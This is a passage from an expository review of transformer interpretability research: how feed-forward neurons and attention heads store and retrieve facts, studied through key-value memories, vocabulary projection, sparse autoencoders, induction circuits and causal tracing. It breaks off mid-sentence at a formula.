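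They also stored facts about books and their authors in a feed-forward layer, froze it, and trained the rest of a one-layer transformer on those facts. They then replaced that layer with one in which 10 per cent of the facts were different, and changed nothing else. The swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of changing the right facts, sparing the others and coping with paraphrases, while the best existing editing method they tried scored 0.55. Facts in a transformer can therefore be as modular as the storage claim suggests. But the researchers had put the facts in one layer before training the rest, so the result is weak evidence about models that learn their facts in the usual way.

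*MLPs are Hebbians* also contains a theorem that any feed-forward layer is exactly an associative memory after a suitable change of kernel. The stored values are the layer's own outputs for a set of inputs, and the kernel is corrected for overlap among the hidden activations. The correction then cancels out and leaves the original layer. This also works for a layer with random weights, provided the inputs are varied enough, so the theorem is not evidence that a layer has learned facts.

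### What gradient descent finds

Theorems of this kind can show that an arrangement of weights is possible and how large it has to be. They establish that a feed-forward layer has the capacity for the facts attributed to it and that attention heads could also hold facts. Because many different weights give the same answers, the theorems cannot show which arrangement training produces. Garcia and colleagues analyze only constructed layers in a single-layer transformer, and a model with dozens of layers could spread one fact over several of them or recall it in steps.

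Some evidence suggests that trained layers differ from the known constructions. Outside a transformer, the most efficient construction by Garcia and colleagues, which fits its matrices to the keys and values, still needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent on the same facts. Training must therefore find weights that store more facts per parameter than any of these constructions, and learning what those weights look like requires examining trained models.

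## What feed-forward neurons respond to and what they write

Every neuron in a feed-forward layer has a key and a value by definition, but what they represent depends on training. Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the origin of the storage claim. They studied a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536.

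### Which texts activate a neuron

The researchers picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. They ran the model on every sentence in its training set and computed each neuron's coefficient for every prefix, meaning the first word, the first two words and so on. Graduate students in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients for each neuron and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three. They called a pattern shallow if the prefixes shared wording, such as the same last word, and semantic if they shared a topic.

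The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television series. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, while semantic patterns were more common in the layers above. A second test, without annotators, measured how deleting a token from a prefix changed the coefficients of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token had more effect than deleting the first, but its effect was weaker in the upper layers, as expected if neurons there respond to topics.

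Some of these patterns are quite loose. A neuron in layer 5 responded to prefixes ending in "press", including "The player is able to press" (a button) and "At the post-match press" (conference). It also responded to "Hard to go back to the game after that news", which is about news but doesn't contain the word "press".

Reading only the strongest examples makes neurons look more specific than they are. In a separate sample of 4,000 prefixes, a typical prefix activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. An average neuron is therefore active on at least a tenth of all prefixes, or about ten million in this training set. The annotators saw only the 25 that activated it most. The study also didn't compare the neurons with random keys. Similar prefixes produce similar vectors, so even a random key will tend to pick out prefixes that have something in common. Three matching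 prefixes out of 25 are therefore less surprising than they would be in a random sample.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons in newer trained models with neurons in models with random weights. In their automatic test, a language model summarises the texts that activate a neuron, then uses the summary to predict whether the neuron will be active on new texts. Neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 on average, where 1 is perfect, and those in a model with random weights scored 0.68. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.75 and 0.66. Both gaps are smaller than the margins of error, so much of what makes a neuron easy to describe may come from the texts rather than from training. When the researchers counted only the ten most active neurons at each token, the scores rose to 0.77 for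 Gemma and 0.81 for Llama. Given the same margins, this is weak evidence that strong activations are easier to describe than the full range.

One of the researchers also judged 50 of the Gemma neurons by hand, using the ten texts that activated each neuron most, and saw no clear pattern in 36 of them. The earlier study found a pattern for every neuron, but its annotators could list several patterns per neuron, and each pattern needed only three prefixes, so the two results may not conflict.

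### Which words a neuron promotes

To interpret the values, Geva, Schuster and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, as the model does with its final vector, and ranked all tokens by the result. This method is vocabulary projection, and it works because the residual stream is a sum. A neuron with coefficient $c$ and value $v$ adds $cv$ to the stream. If no later layer alters or cancels that contribution, and ignoring the final rescaling, the score of token $w$ changes by

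$$c\,(v \cdot e_w)$$

where $e_w$ is the token's vector in the output matrix. Since the softmax exponentiates scores, the neuron multiplies the token's probability by $\exp(c\, v \cdot e_w)$ before normalisation. For example, if $v \cdot e_w$ is 0.5 for "Paris" and the coefficient is 2, the score of "Paris" rises by 1. Its probability then grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to any token whose score the neuron leaves alone.

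A larger coefficient strengthens these effects without changing their order, so a researcher can read the ranking from the weights without running a prompt. In a gated layer the coefficient can be negative, in which case the neuron suppresses the tokens at the top of its list.

For every neuron, the researchers compared the top token of its value with the token that followed its strongest prefix in the training text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. Random choice is a weak baseline, since always guessing "the" would be right about 5 per cent of the time in English text. Some of the matches may therefore only reflect common words.

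Individual neurons give clearer evidence. One neuron in layer 15 gave its highest probability to the token "part", and that word followed 92 per cent of the 50 prefixes that activated the neuron most strongly, as in "owing in large part". This neuron has stored an association from training, which is consistent with the storage claim. But the association is a stock phrase, and such neurons are uncommon. Even among the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability, only 46 had a top token that followed at least one of their 50 strongest prefixes.

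The comparison may be too strict, since a value can promote a group of related words. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) therefore asked annotators to look for themes shared by at least four of each value's top 30 tokens. They used the same Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2, again with ten random neurons per layer. One GPT-2 value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words.

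This time the researchers also gave the annotators random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones. In the Wikipedia model, 55 per cent of the top tokens fitted a theme, compared with 23 per cent for random vectors, and all the themes in the random vectors were groups of names. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. The lists contain real structure, though most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no theme. The researchers think the annotators missed some themes, because they had to recognise themes such as villages near European rivers from fragments of words.

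A value's word list does not show that the model uses the value that way, so the researchers ran a causal test. They chose ten GPT-2 values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at 3. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the model also became slightly worse at predicting text. The result depended heavily on the choice of values, since ten picked with an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7 per cent. Still, the test confirms that at least some values affect the output as their lists suggest.

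Projection is least reliable in lower layers, because many later layers process what those layers write before it reaches the output. A value there may signal something to another layer that no list of tokens can describe. For this reason, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, used layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the stream is closest to the space of the output matrix. In Gemma-2-2B they could also use layer 4, because that model has the same matrix for input and output tokens.

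### How the neurons add up

A layer's output is the sum of hundreds of active values, and its top token is usually not the top token of any of them. In every layer examined in the Wikipedia model, the layer's top token matched none of its 4,096 neurons' top tokens in at least about 68 per cent of cases. When at least one neuron's top token did match, the token was often a common word such as "the" or "of" (60 per cent of these cases), or the prefix had fewer than five tokens (43 per cent). Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggest that single neurons may hold very common patterns, while other patterns require a combination of neurons.

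Layers combine in a similar way. After a feed-forward layer adds its output to the stream, the stream's top token usually stays the same, even though the layer's own top token is different. When the stream's top token does change, it rarely becomes the layer's top token. More often, the new top token is a compromise that ranked first in neither the stream nor the layer's output. The researchers guessed that a feed-forward layer might work by lowering the probability of the stream's current top token.

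The 2022 study tested that guess and found little support for it. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer of the Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2. In GPT-2, when a token rose to the top and stayed there, these neurons changed its score by 1.3 on average, and the strongest of them added 8.5. When a token lost the top position, the average change was only 0.1, which suggests that it was overtaken because other tokens' scores rose. In the Wikipedia model, the averages were near zero in both cases, and the evidence for promotion comes only from the strongest neurons. In the last few layers of both models, however, a small group of neurons strongly lowers the top token's score.

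A layer's whole output is also harder to interpret than the individual values it sums. When annotators examined projections of whole layer outputs instead of single values, only 20 per cent of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 12 per cent in GPT-2 fitted a theme, excluding themes made of function words and punctuation. This supports using the neuron as the unit of analysis, although the 2022 paper also notes that combinations of values could have meanings that no single value has.

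The two studies describe neurons as pattern detectors whose outputs add up to a prediction. This is compatible with the claim that feed-forward layers store information, since both the patterns and the words the neurons promote come from training. But neither study tested facts such as (France, capital, Paris), and a value that promotes food and drink does not contain such a fact. The evidence for the single "knowledge neurons" that Dai and colleagues proposed comes from changing neurons rather than reading them.

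### An attempt to decode how a model looks up athletes' sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how individual neurons retrieve one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. They included only athletes whose correct sport the model gave a probability above 50 per cent.

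The Google DeepMind team first reduced the model to the parts needed for this task. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five feed-forward layers (2 to 6, counting from zero) then turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can identify the sport. For two-token names, the researchers could replace the first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and the five feed-forward layers still gave the right sport for 86 per cent of the athletes.

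This is good evidence for the storage claim at the level of layers. For most names, the sport can be identified only from both parts together, and in the reduced model only feed-forward layers can combine them. The evidence covers one relation with three possible answers. Some of the information is also present earlier, since a classifier does better than chance even on the vectors for the separate tokens.

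The lookup can't be linear. If a linear map gives high basketball scores to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also give one to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the two pairs contain the same names and so have the same total. A single neuron can solve this by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and $b$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else.

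The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons in layers 2 to 6 work in parallel like this, each responding to several full names and writing everything the model knows about those people. The Google DeepMind team tested three consequences of it, and all three failed:

- If the neurons worked in parallel, the five layers would not need each other's output. When the researchers cut the connections between layers, performance dropped significantly.
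- If a neuron recognised a person and wrote all the facts about them, the same neurons would matter for every fact. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Knowing which neurons mattered for one fact said almost nothing about which mattered for another, apart from two facts that were both years.
- If the neurons that write the sport also combined the two names, the combining would happen in their own activation function. In the median case only about 23 per cent of it did, so earlier layers must have done most of the work.

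A second hypothesis is that the first few layers scramble each name into a code with no resemblance to other names, and later layers use that code to look up the sport. If the early layers only scrambled names, the classifier should not be able to detect the sport until the lookup begins. But its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and known names produced larger outputs than unknown ones from the start. A weaker version, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also store some information, fits the data. However, it is less informative because the researchers could not find a way to refute it.

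One neuron in layer 5 does respond to baseball players. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.17 to 0.28. But it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so it doesn't represent only baseball.

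Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up on explaining the lookup at the level of neurons after six to seven months of full-time work. They argue that this kind of fact may not have the kind of explanation they wanted. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict what George Brett plays, so there is no general rule for the model to learn, and nothing in training favours weights that a person can read. The five layers also contain about 50,000 neurons, and the 1,500 facts in the test were too few to determine what each one does. Small models that they trained only to memorise random pairs were no easier to interpret.

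One would expect their failure if the model stores facts as in the construction by Nichani and colleagues, where every neuron holds a mixture of many facts. The failure doesn't prove this, because a better method might find structure that the team missed.

### Alternatives to the neuron

If neurons mix several things, a different unit of analysis may separate them. The most popular tool for finding such units is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a large dictionary of vectors, called features, using only a few at a time. A related tool, the transcoder, learns to approximate the feed-forward layer's output from its input, also using only a few features at a time.

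Ye and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders and transcoders had surprisingly little advantage over the feed-forward layer's own neurons. On the automatic test of descriptions, sparse autoencoder features scored 0.78 for Gemma and 0.82 for Llama, about the same as the feed-forward layer when only its ten most active neurons are counted. In the manual check, the annotator found no pattern in 35 of 50 autoencoder features, compared with 36 of 50 neurons. Only 23 transcoder features had no pattern, mainly because the transcoder had more features for surface details such as a particular word.

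The methods score similarly but often find different things. Of the 9,216 neurons in the Gemma layer, only 527 had a value pointing in nearly the same direction as a transcoder feature, and 41 per cent had no counterpart that was even loosely similar. The transcoder may have split mixed neurons into cleaner parts, or it may have produced features that the layer doesn't use. Ye and colleagues could not tell which. If the layer doesn't use a feature, that feature is not evidence of what the model has stored.

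Other methods work more directly with the model's own weights and activations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes features as combinations of a few neurons that tend to be active together. For example, features for JavaScript and Python combine into a feature for programming. Features found this way steered the model's output more effectively than features from sparse autoencoders, which suggests that the useful unit is often a group of neurons.

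Avrahamy and colleagues instead split single neurons. They noticed that when a neuron stands for one clear concept, its projection gives a few tokens extreme scores and leaves the rest near zero. Their method starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for nearby directions with this property. After finding one, it excludes that direction's main tokens and searches again, up to 50 times. The search uses only the weights, not text.

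To test each direction, the researchers had a language model write sentences that matched its description and sentences that did not. A direction passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 71 per cent of the directions passed, compared with 49 per cent for the best method that used sparse autoencoders and 25 per cent by chance. In the two Gemma layers, fewer than half passed. The researchers also combined the directions into a description of the whole neuron. In comparisons, these combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on the neuron's strongest examples. This is consistent with the concern that the strongest examples show only part of what a neuron does.

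A third approach, which Millidge and Black introduced in 2022, ignores neurons and uses the singular value decomposition. This is a standard way to write any matrix as a sum

$$W = \sum_r \sigma_r\, a_r b_r^{\top}$$

in which the $a_r$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $b_r$. Each term detects the direction $b_r$ in the input and writes $a_r$ in response, with strength $\sigma_r$. The sum has the same form as the linear associative memory, with keys $b_r$ and values $a_r$, but without any crosstalk. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, applied it to the feed-forward matrices of the GPT-2 family and report that the terms are interpretable pairs of a detector and an effect. They also measured how much each pair contributes to a prediction. Because their method requires no training, it is orders of magnitude faster than sparse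 autoencoders. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) makes a similar observation about attention heads.

Every matrix, even a random one, has a singular value decomposition, so the decomposition is evidence of storage only if its pairs of singular vectors have a meaning. A feed-forward matrix in the smallest GPT-2 has at most 768 such pairs, compared with 3,072 neurons. If a layer stores more than 768 associations by letting their keys overlap, as the efficient constructions do, not every association can have its own pair. The pairs may still reveal broad themes that many associations share.

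## What attention heads match on and what they copy

Whether an attention head selects by similarity depends on the QK match it has learned. Apart from scaling, a head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$x_i\,M\,x_j^{\top}, \qquad M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

If $M$ were the identity matrix, the head would compare the two stream vectors directly, but training can produce other matrices. Suppose the vectors have only two entries and $M$ has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). A token with the vector (1, 0) then gives a score of 1 to a token with the vector (0, 1) and a score of 0 to a copy of itself. If the two tokens swap roles, the score is 0. The head's scores depend on content, as the matching claim requires, but they are asymmetric, and the best match is between vectors at right angles.

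### What heads first learn to look for

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived the form of the QK match early in training. They analysed an attention-only transformer and approximated its weights by the largest term of the gradient. This term depends on three statistics of the training text: how often one word directly follows another, how interchangeable two words are, and which words tend to appear earlier in the same text. For the QK match, they combine into a score for how well an earlier word predicts what will follow the current one. In a story about a pond, for example, a head at "colourful" should attend to "pond", even though the two words are not similar in meaning, because "pond" makes "fish" more likely as the next word.

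The QK match also develops later than the other weights. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the leading term grows roughly as $s\eta$ for the output matrix, $(s\eta)^2$ for the value matrices and $(s\eta)^4$ for the QK match. In the period the theorem covers, $s\eta$ is well below one, so the higher powers are smaller. The model starts to learn what a token contributes to a prediction before it learns which tokens to read. The QK match then favours tokens whose contribution already helps the prediction.

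To test this, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only model on simple children's stories. They compared its weights with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. At the higher of two learning rates, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary transformer with feed-forward layers, each layer's average QK match also agreed strongly with the prediction early in training, except in the first layer. As training continued, the weights drifted from the prediction and individual heads specialised, fastest in the middle of the three layers examined. The theory therefore explains where matching starts better than what a fully trained head does.

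### Copying words that could come next

Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models small enough for them to check what the trained heads do. For every head in a one-layer model, the OV map can be expanded into a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a weighted set of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the set raise their own scores, which amounts to copying.

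In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones. By this measure, those heads mainly copy. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can be wrong. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet the first token lowers its own score. But reading the largest entries of the tables led to the same conclusion.

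These heads attend to earlier tokens that could come next, which need not resemble the current token. A typical tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space before it, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, for example after an opening quotation mark. Some heads have learned to match the query at "R" with the key at an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

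Because the QK match and the OV map work separately, what a head writes when it attends to a token doesn't depend on which token it attends from. To make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, a head must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

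Attention heads can also copy a property of a word instead of the word itself. In slightly larger models, researchers often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

### Position and resting tokens

Content has little effect on where some heads attend. In the one-layer models, a few heads attend much more to certain relative positions than to others, and one attends to either the current token or the previous one.

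A head can do this if the stream contains a code for position. Suppose one pair of entries in the vector at position $p$ is $(\cos \omega p, \sin \omega p)$. $W_Q$ can rotate this pair back by the angle $\omega$, so that the query at position $i$ carries the code for $i-1$. Its dot product with the code at position $j$ is

$$\cos\bigl(\omega\,(i-1-j)\bigr)$$

which is highest at $j = i-1$, whatever the tokens are. A single pair would also match positions a full cycle away, but several pairs with different values of $\omega$ remove this ambiguity.

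Other heads match on content, but often no token fits. Their weights must still add up to one, and Elhage and colleagues observed that these heads then put weight on certain default tokens, often the first token of the text, where the value vector is small. A high attention weight on such a token means very little. If a head puts 90 per cent of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10 per cent on another token whose value vector has length 5, the contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The researchers therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before they interpret an attention pattern.

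### The induction circuit

With two layers, heads can work together. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. On a text of the form "A B … A", the circuit that Elhage and colleagues found works as follows:

1. At B, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and adds information about A to the stream.
2. At the second A, a head in the second layer computes a query from A.
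3. This query matches the key at B, because that key now contains information about A.
4. The second head's OV map copies B, which raises B's score as the next token.

In symbols, let $W'_V W'_O$ be the OV map of the first-layer head. The score that the second head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ then contains the term

$$x_i\, M\,\bigl(x_{j-1} W'_V W'_O\bigr)^{\top}$$

The head reads from position $j$, but this term compares the token at $i$ with the token at $j-1$. It is large when the two tokens are the same, provided that $M$ and the first head's OV map together roughly match each token with itself.

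To test the circuit, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Random tokens have no meaning to match and no usual order, so only their identity can explain this result. The weights also fit this explanation, since both the matching term and the OV map had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head.

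At the second A, the attention weight is on B because the first-layer head has copied the first A to B's position, where it matches the second A. A reader who saw only the attention weights might conclude that the model represents A and B as related.

The simplest version of this circuit would also fail on the earlier example about Lena's cat. The prompt ends in "cat", and the earlier "cat" was followed by "named", so the head would promote "named" instead of "Biscuit". Some two-layer models have a first-layer head that looks slightly further back, presumably so the match can cover more than one token. Most heads in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied didn't combine with heads in the other layer. Elhage and colleagues also report that large language models form many induction heads from the same basic parts, and Olsson and colleagues hypothesised in 2022 that these heads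 underlie much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from a prompt.

Later work has described other kinds of copying. Feucht and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy tokens from those that copy a word's meaning and so can work across different wordings. Wu and colleagues (2024) use the term "retrieval heads" for heads that copy relevant information from a long prompt. Both categories are based on what a head copies, and a head that copies meaning could still find it by matching on something else.

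### Replacing graded similarity with exact matches

If a head only has to find the same token again, graded similarity may be unnecessary. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, built transformers without it. Each head reduces its queries and keys to their signs, so that each is a string of 64 plus and minus ones, and returns

$$o_i = v_{\ell}, \qquad \ell = \max\{\,j < i : k_j = q_i\,\}$$

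The head returns the value at the latest earlier position whose key equals the query in every entry. If no key matches, it returns zero, so it doesn't need a default position to attend to. Because this rule isn't differentiable, training starts with a soft version and gradually hardens it.

One recall test lists pairs of random tokens, then gives the first token of each pair in a new order, and the model must supply the partners. A two-layer model that used the exact rule, with one head per layer, recalled up to 4,096 pairs almost perfectly after training only on prompts with 8 pairs. Ordinary transformers could also store many pairs, but they didn't learn the task when Brösamle trained them directly on longer lists, so he increased the number of pairs in stages. Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention with a fixed-size memory, failed when there were too many pairs.

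The exact-match model solved the task with the induction circuit. The circuit is easy to see in this model because each head reads from at most one position. The ordinary transformer used the same circuit but also spread some attention weight over other tokens. When a token had several partners, the exact-match model predicted the most recent one, while the ordinary transformer divided its prediction among them.

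On ordinary text, exact matching did less well. Brösamle trained language models that use it, with up to 834 million parameters. Those with 77 million or more performed only as well as ordinary transformers with 55 to 57 per cent as many parameters. They were also worse than ordinary transformers at recalling rare phrases from earlier in a document. At the longest distances, however, an earlier occurrence of the phrase raised the probability of the right token by a factor of about eight on average, compared with a factor of two in gated DeltaNet.

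Graded matching may therefore be useful for language, but the gap could also come from the training method. Around 10 per cent of the heads in the largest model never found a match, and training a smaller model for longer made its recall worse. Exact matching could still capture meaning, because the 64 signs come from learned projections and two synonyms could receive the same code. After 16,000 tokens of text, each head of the largest model held only about 1,700 different keys on average, so many positions must have shared a key, either because the same tokens recurred or because different tokens had the same code.

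### Swapping the keys and values of two prompts

Researchers can test the roles of keys and values in ordinary language models by exchanging them between prompts. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases such a test on the encoding specificity principle, which the psychologists Tulving and Thomson proposed in 1973. It holds that people remember something when the cues available at recall overlap with those present when they learned it. In the paper's analogy, queries and keys hold the cues and values hold the content.

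The researchers tested models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of prompts that had the same number of tokens but different expected answers. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other prompt. When they replaced only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50 per cent (Olmo 2) to 90 per cent (Qwen 2.5) of cases. When they replaced both, the models did so in every case.

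The way attention works makes these two results less surprising. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so the information it delivers has to come from those values. If the keys and values are swapped in every layer, the last position can read only the other prompt, so the model will almost inevitably give that prompt's answer.

Swapping only the keys is more informative about the matching claim. The correct values were still present, yet the models gave the correct answer only about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, and they didn't switch to the other answer. Dinh and colleagues compare this to forgetting something that is still in memory. The prompts had the same length, so heads that select only by position would have read the same places and accuracy would not have dropped. The drop therefore shows that the content of the keys helps determine where heads read.

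They also hypothesised that the cues are keywords. For each model, they collected passages from well-known books that the model could continue word for word. They then set the keys of certain words to zero, in only one to four heads for most models. Zeroing the keys of keywords, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, generally reduced recitation more than zeroing those of random words, except in the two Llama 2 models. In Olmo 2, where they changed every head, recitation fell sharply for keywords and hardly at all for random words.

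Setting the keywords' keys to zero was meant to stop the model from attending to them, but it makes their scores zero, not their weights. If the other tokens have scores of −2, a keyword gets about seven times as much weight as each of them. The words that mattered most were not always keywords. Recitation fell most when the intervention was applied to words chosen by a general method for explaining a model's output, which for *Alice* included "be", "might", "an" and "had". Intervening on those words also made the text more repetitive, so part of the effect may be general damage. The experiment supports the view that attention supplies cues for recalling memorised text, but it doesn't establish that those cues are mainly topic words.

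### Gathering clues for a memory in the value matrix

Cues can also lead a model to the wrong memory. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, found that GPT-2 correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answers "Chicago" if the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" comes first. They tested GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and versions of Gemma on 21,919 prompts, for instance adding "Do not think of Guam" before a question whose answer isn't Guam. The added sentence made the models prefer the wrong answer more often, and repeating it strengthened the effect. Sentences with a related word, such as "France" when the wrong answer was "French", also had this effect, so the models weren't only copying. These models are old and fairly small, and the instruction-tuned Gemma handled "not" better.

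To explain the effect, the researchers designed a task in which the prompt doesn't contain the answer but has many tokens close to it. Each token stands for a list of $m$ yes-or-no properties, and the tokens in a prompt tend to differ from the answer in only a few of them. If the answer were "Paris", for example, the prompt might contain "capital" and "France". A transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer has to find the answer.

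Jiang and colleagues proved that it can do so, given a long enough prompt, without any matching. In their construction $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are zero, so the head attends equally to every token and simply averages the prompt. The value matrix is an associative memory that maps close neighbours to the answer:

$$W_V = \sum_{t} e_t \Bigl(\sum_{t' \in N_1(t)} e_{t'}\Bigr)^{\!\top}$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $N_1(t)$ contains its neighbours, the tokens that differ from it in exactly one property. Suppose there are three properties, the answer is 000, and the prompt contains 100, 010 and 001 once each. All three are neighbours of 000, so 000 scores 1. The token 110 scores 2/3 because only 100 and 010 are its neighbours. If $W_V$ were the identity matrix and the embeddings were orthogonal, 000 would score zero because it doesn't appear in the prompt.

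Trained models came close to this construction. When the researchers replaced a trained value matrix with the constructed one, accuracy didn't fall significantly. Attention holds the associations, as in the attention-only construction by Nichani and colleagues, but here the model had no feed-forward layer to store them in.

Matching became useful when the task had more structure. In one variant, the first property divides the tokens into two clusters. The informative tokens in a prompt all belong to the answer's cluster, while the rest are random. The last token always comes from the answer's cluster, so a head can use it to filter the others. The trained heads attended more to tokens from the same cluster. They selected by similarity of meaning, at least in the artificial sense of a shared property, because it helped separate the informative tokens from the random ones.

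### Semantic clusters in OV maps

A head's output can be organised by meaning even if its matching isn't. Millidge and Black applied the singular value decomposition to the OV maps of GPT-2 medium and projected the resulting directions onto the vocabulary. One head in a late layer had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and journals, and social media. Another head covered places, such as countries and cities. In later layers, they judged about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions in a weight matrix to be interpretable, though a head's first direction often contained only very common words.

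One objection is that if two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can mix their directions, so the individual word lists would mean little. Millidge and Black replied that a head's 64 singular values are reasonably well spaced. Another objection is that semantic clusters also appear when one decomposes a table of how often words occur in documents, an old technique in information retrieval. The clusters may therefore reflect which words occur together in text rather than how a head uses them. Deleting a direction did change the scores of related words more than those of unrelated ones, which is some evidence that the model uses that direction. But it was often hard to change the model's output this way, apparently because other layers had similar effects.

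The same method didn't find semantic directions in the QK match. Millidge suspected that attention often matches on grammar rather than meaning. If so, lists of words with similar meanings would not describe the match. One method's failure doesn't prove this, but it is a reason not to use the clusters a head writes to infer how it selects tokens.

### When "semantic similarity" is the right description

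Heads can also match on a role that a token has only in the current prompt. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the internal vectors at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a prompt in which Eve is the daughter of Daisy and the mother of Fiona. Gemma-3-27B then treated Alice, not Daisy, as Eve's mother and Carol, not Fiona, as her daughter. The vectors had therefore carried Eve's name and its place in the family tree, but not the names of her relatives.

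Qin and colleagues describe such a vector as approximately $\phi_{\text{name}} + \phi_{\text{role}}$. A head can therefore match on either part, depending on which its $W_K$ preserves. They report that one small set of keys and values retrieves the role for a given name, and a separate set retrieves the name for a given role. Larger models could still solve the task when the names were random three-letter strings, which have no meanings to compare.

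"Semantic similarity" accurately describes heads that select tokens because they share a topic or property with the query, as in the clustered task of Jiang and colleagues. It does not describe heads that select by position, perform induction on random tokens, or look up roles. It is also misleading for the associations that Im and colleagues found early in training, since "pond" helps predict what follows "colourful" without resembling it. One can test a particular head by replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym. A head that selects by meaning should still attend to the new word, but a head that matches only identical tokens should not.

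## Tracing a fact through a trained model

Inspecting individual neurons and heads shows what each could contribute to an answer. To find out which ones a model depends on to recall a particular fact, researchers change the model's activations while it processes the prompt. The best-known method is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied to GPT-family models. It is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, and it uses the same prompt for both runs.

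### Causal tracing

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", the method has three steps:

1. The researcher runs the model normally and saves all its activations.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here the name of the tower, and runs the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run, but at one position and one layer replaces the activation with the saved one. The layers above then continue from this mixture of clean and noisy vectors.

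If $P$ is the probability of the right answer in each run, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored activation are

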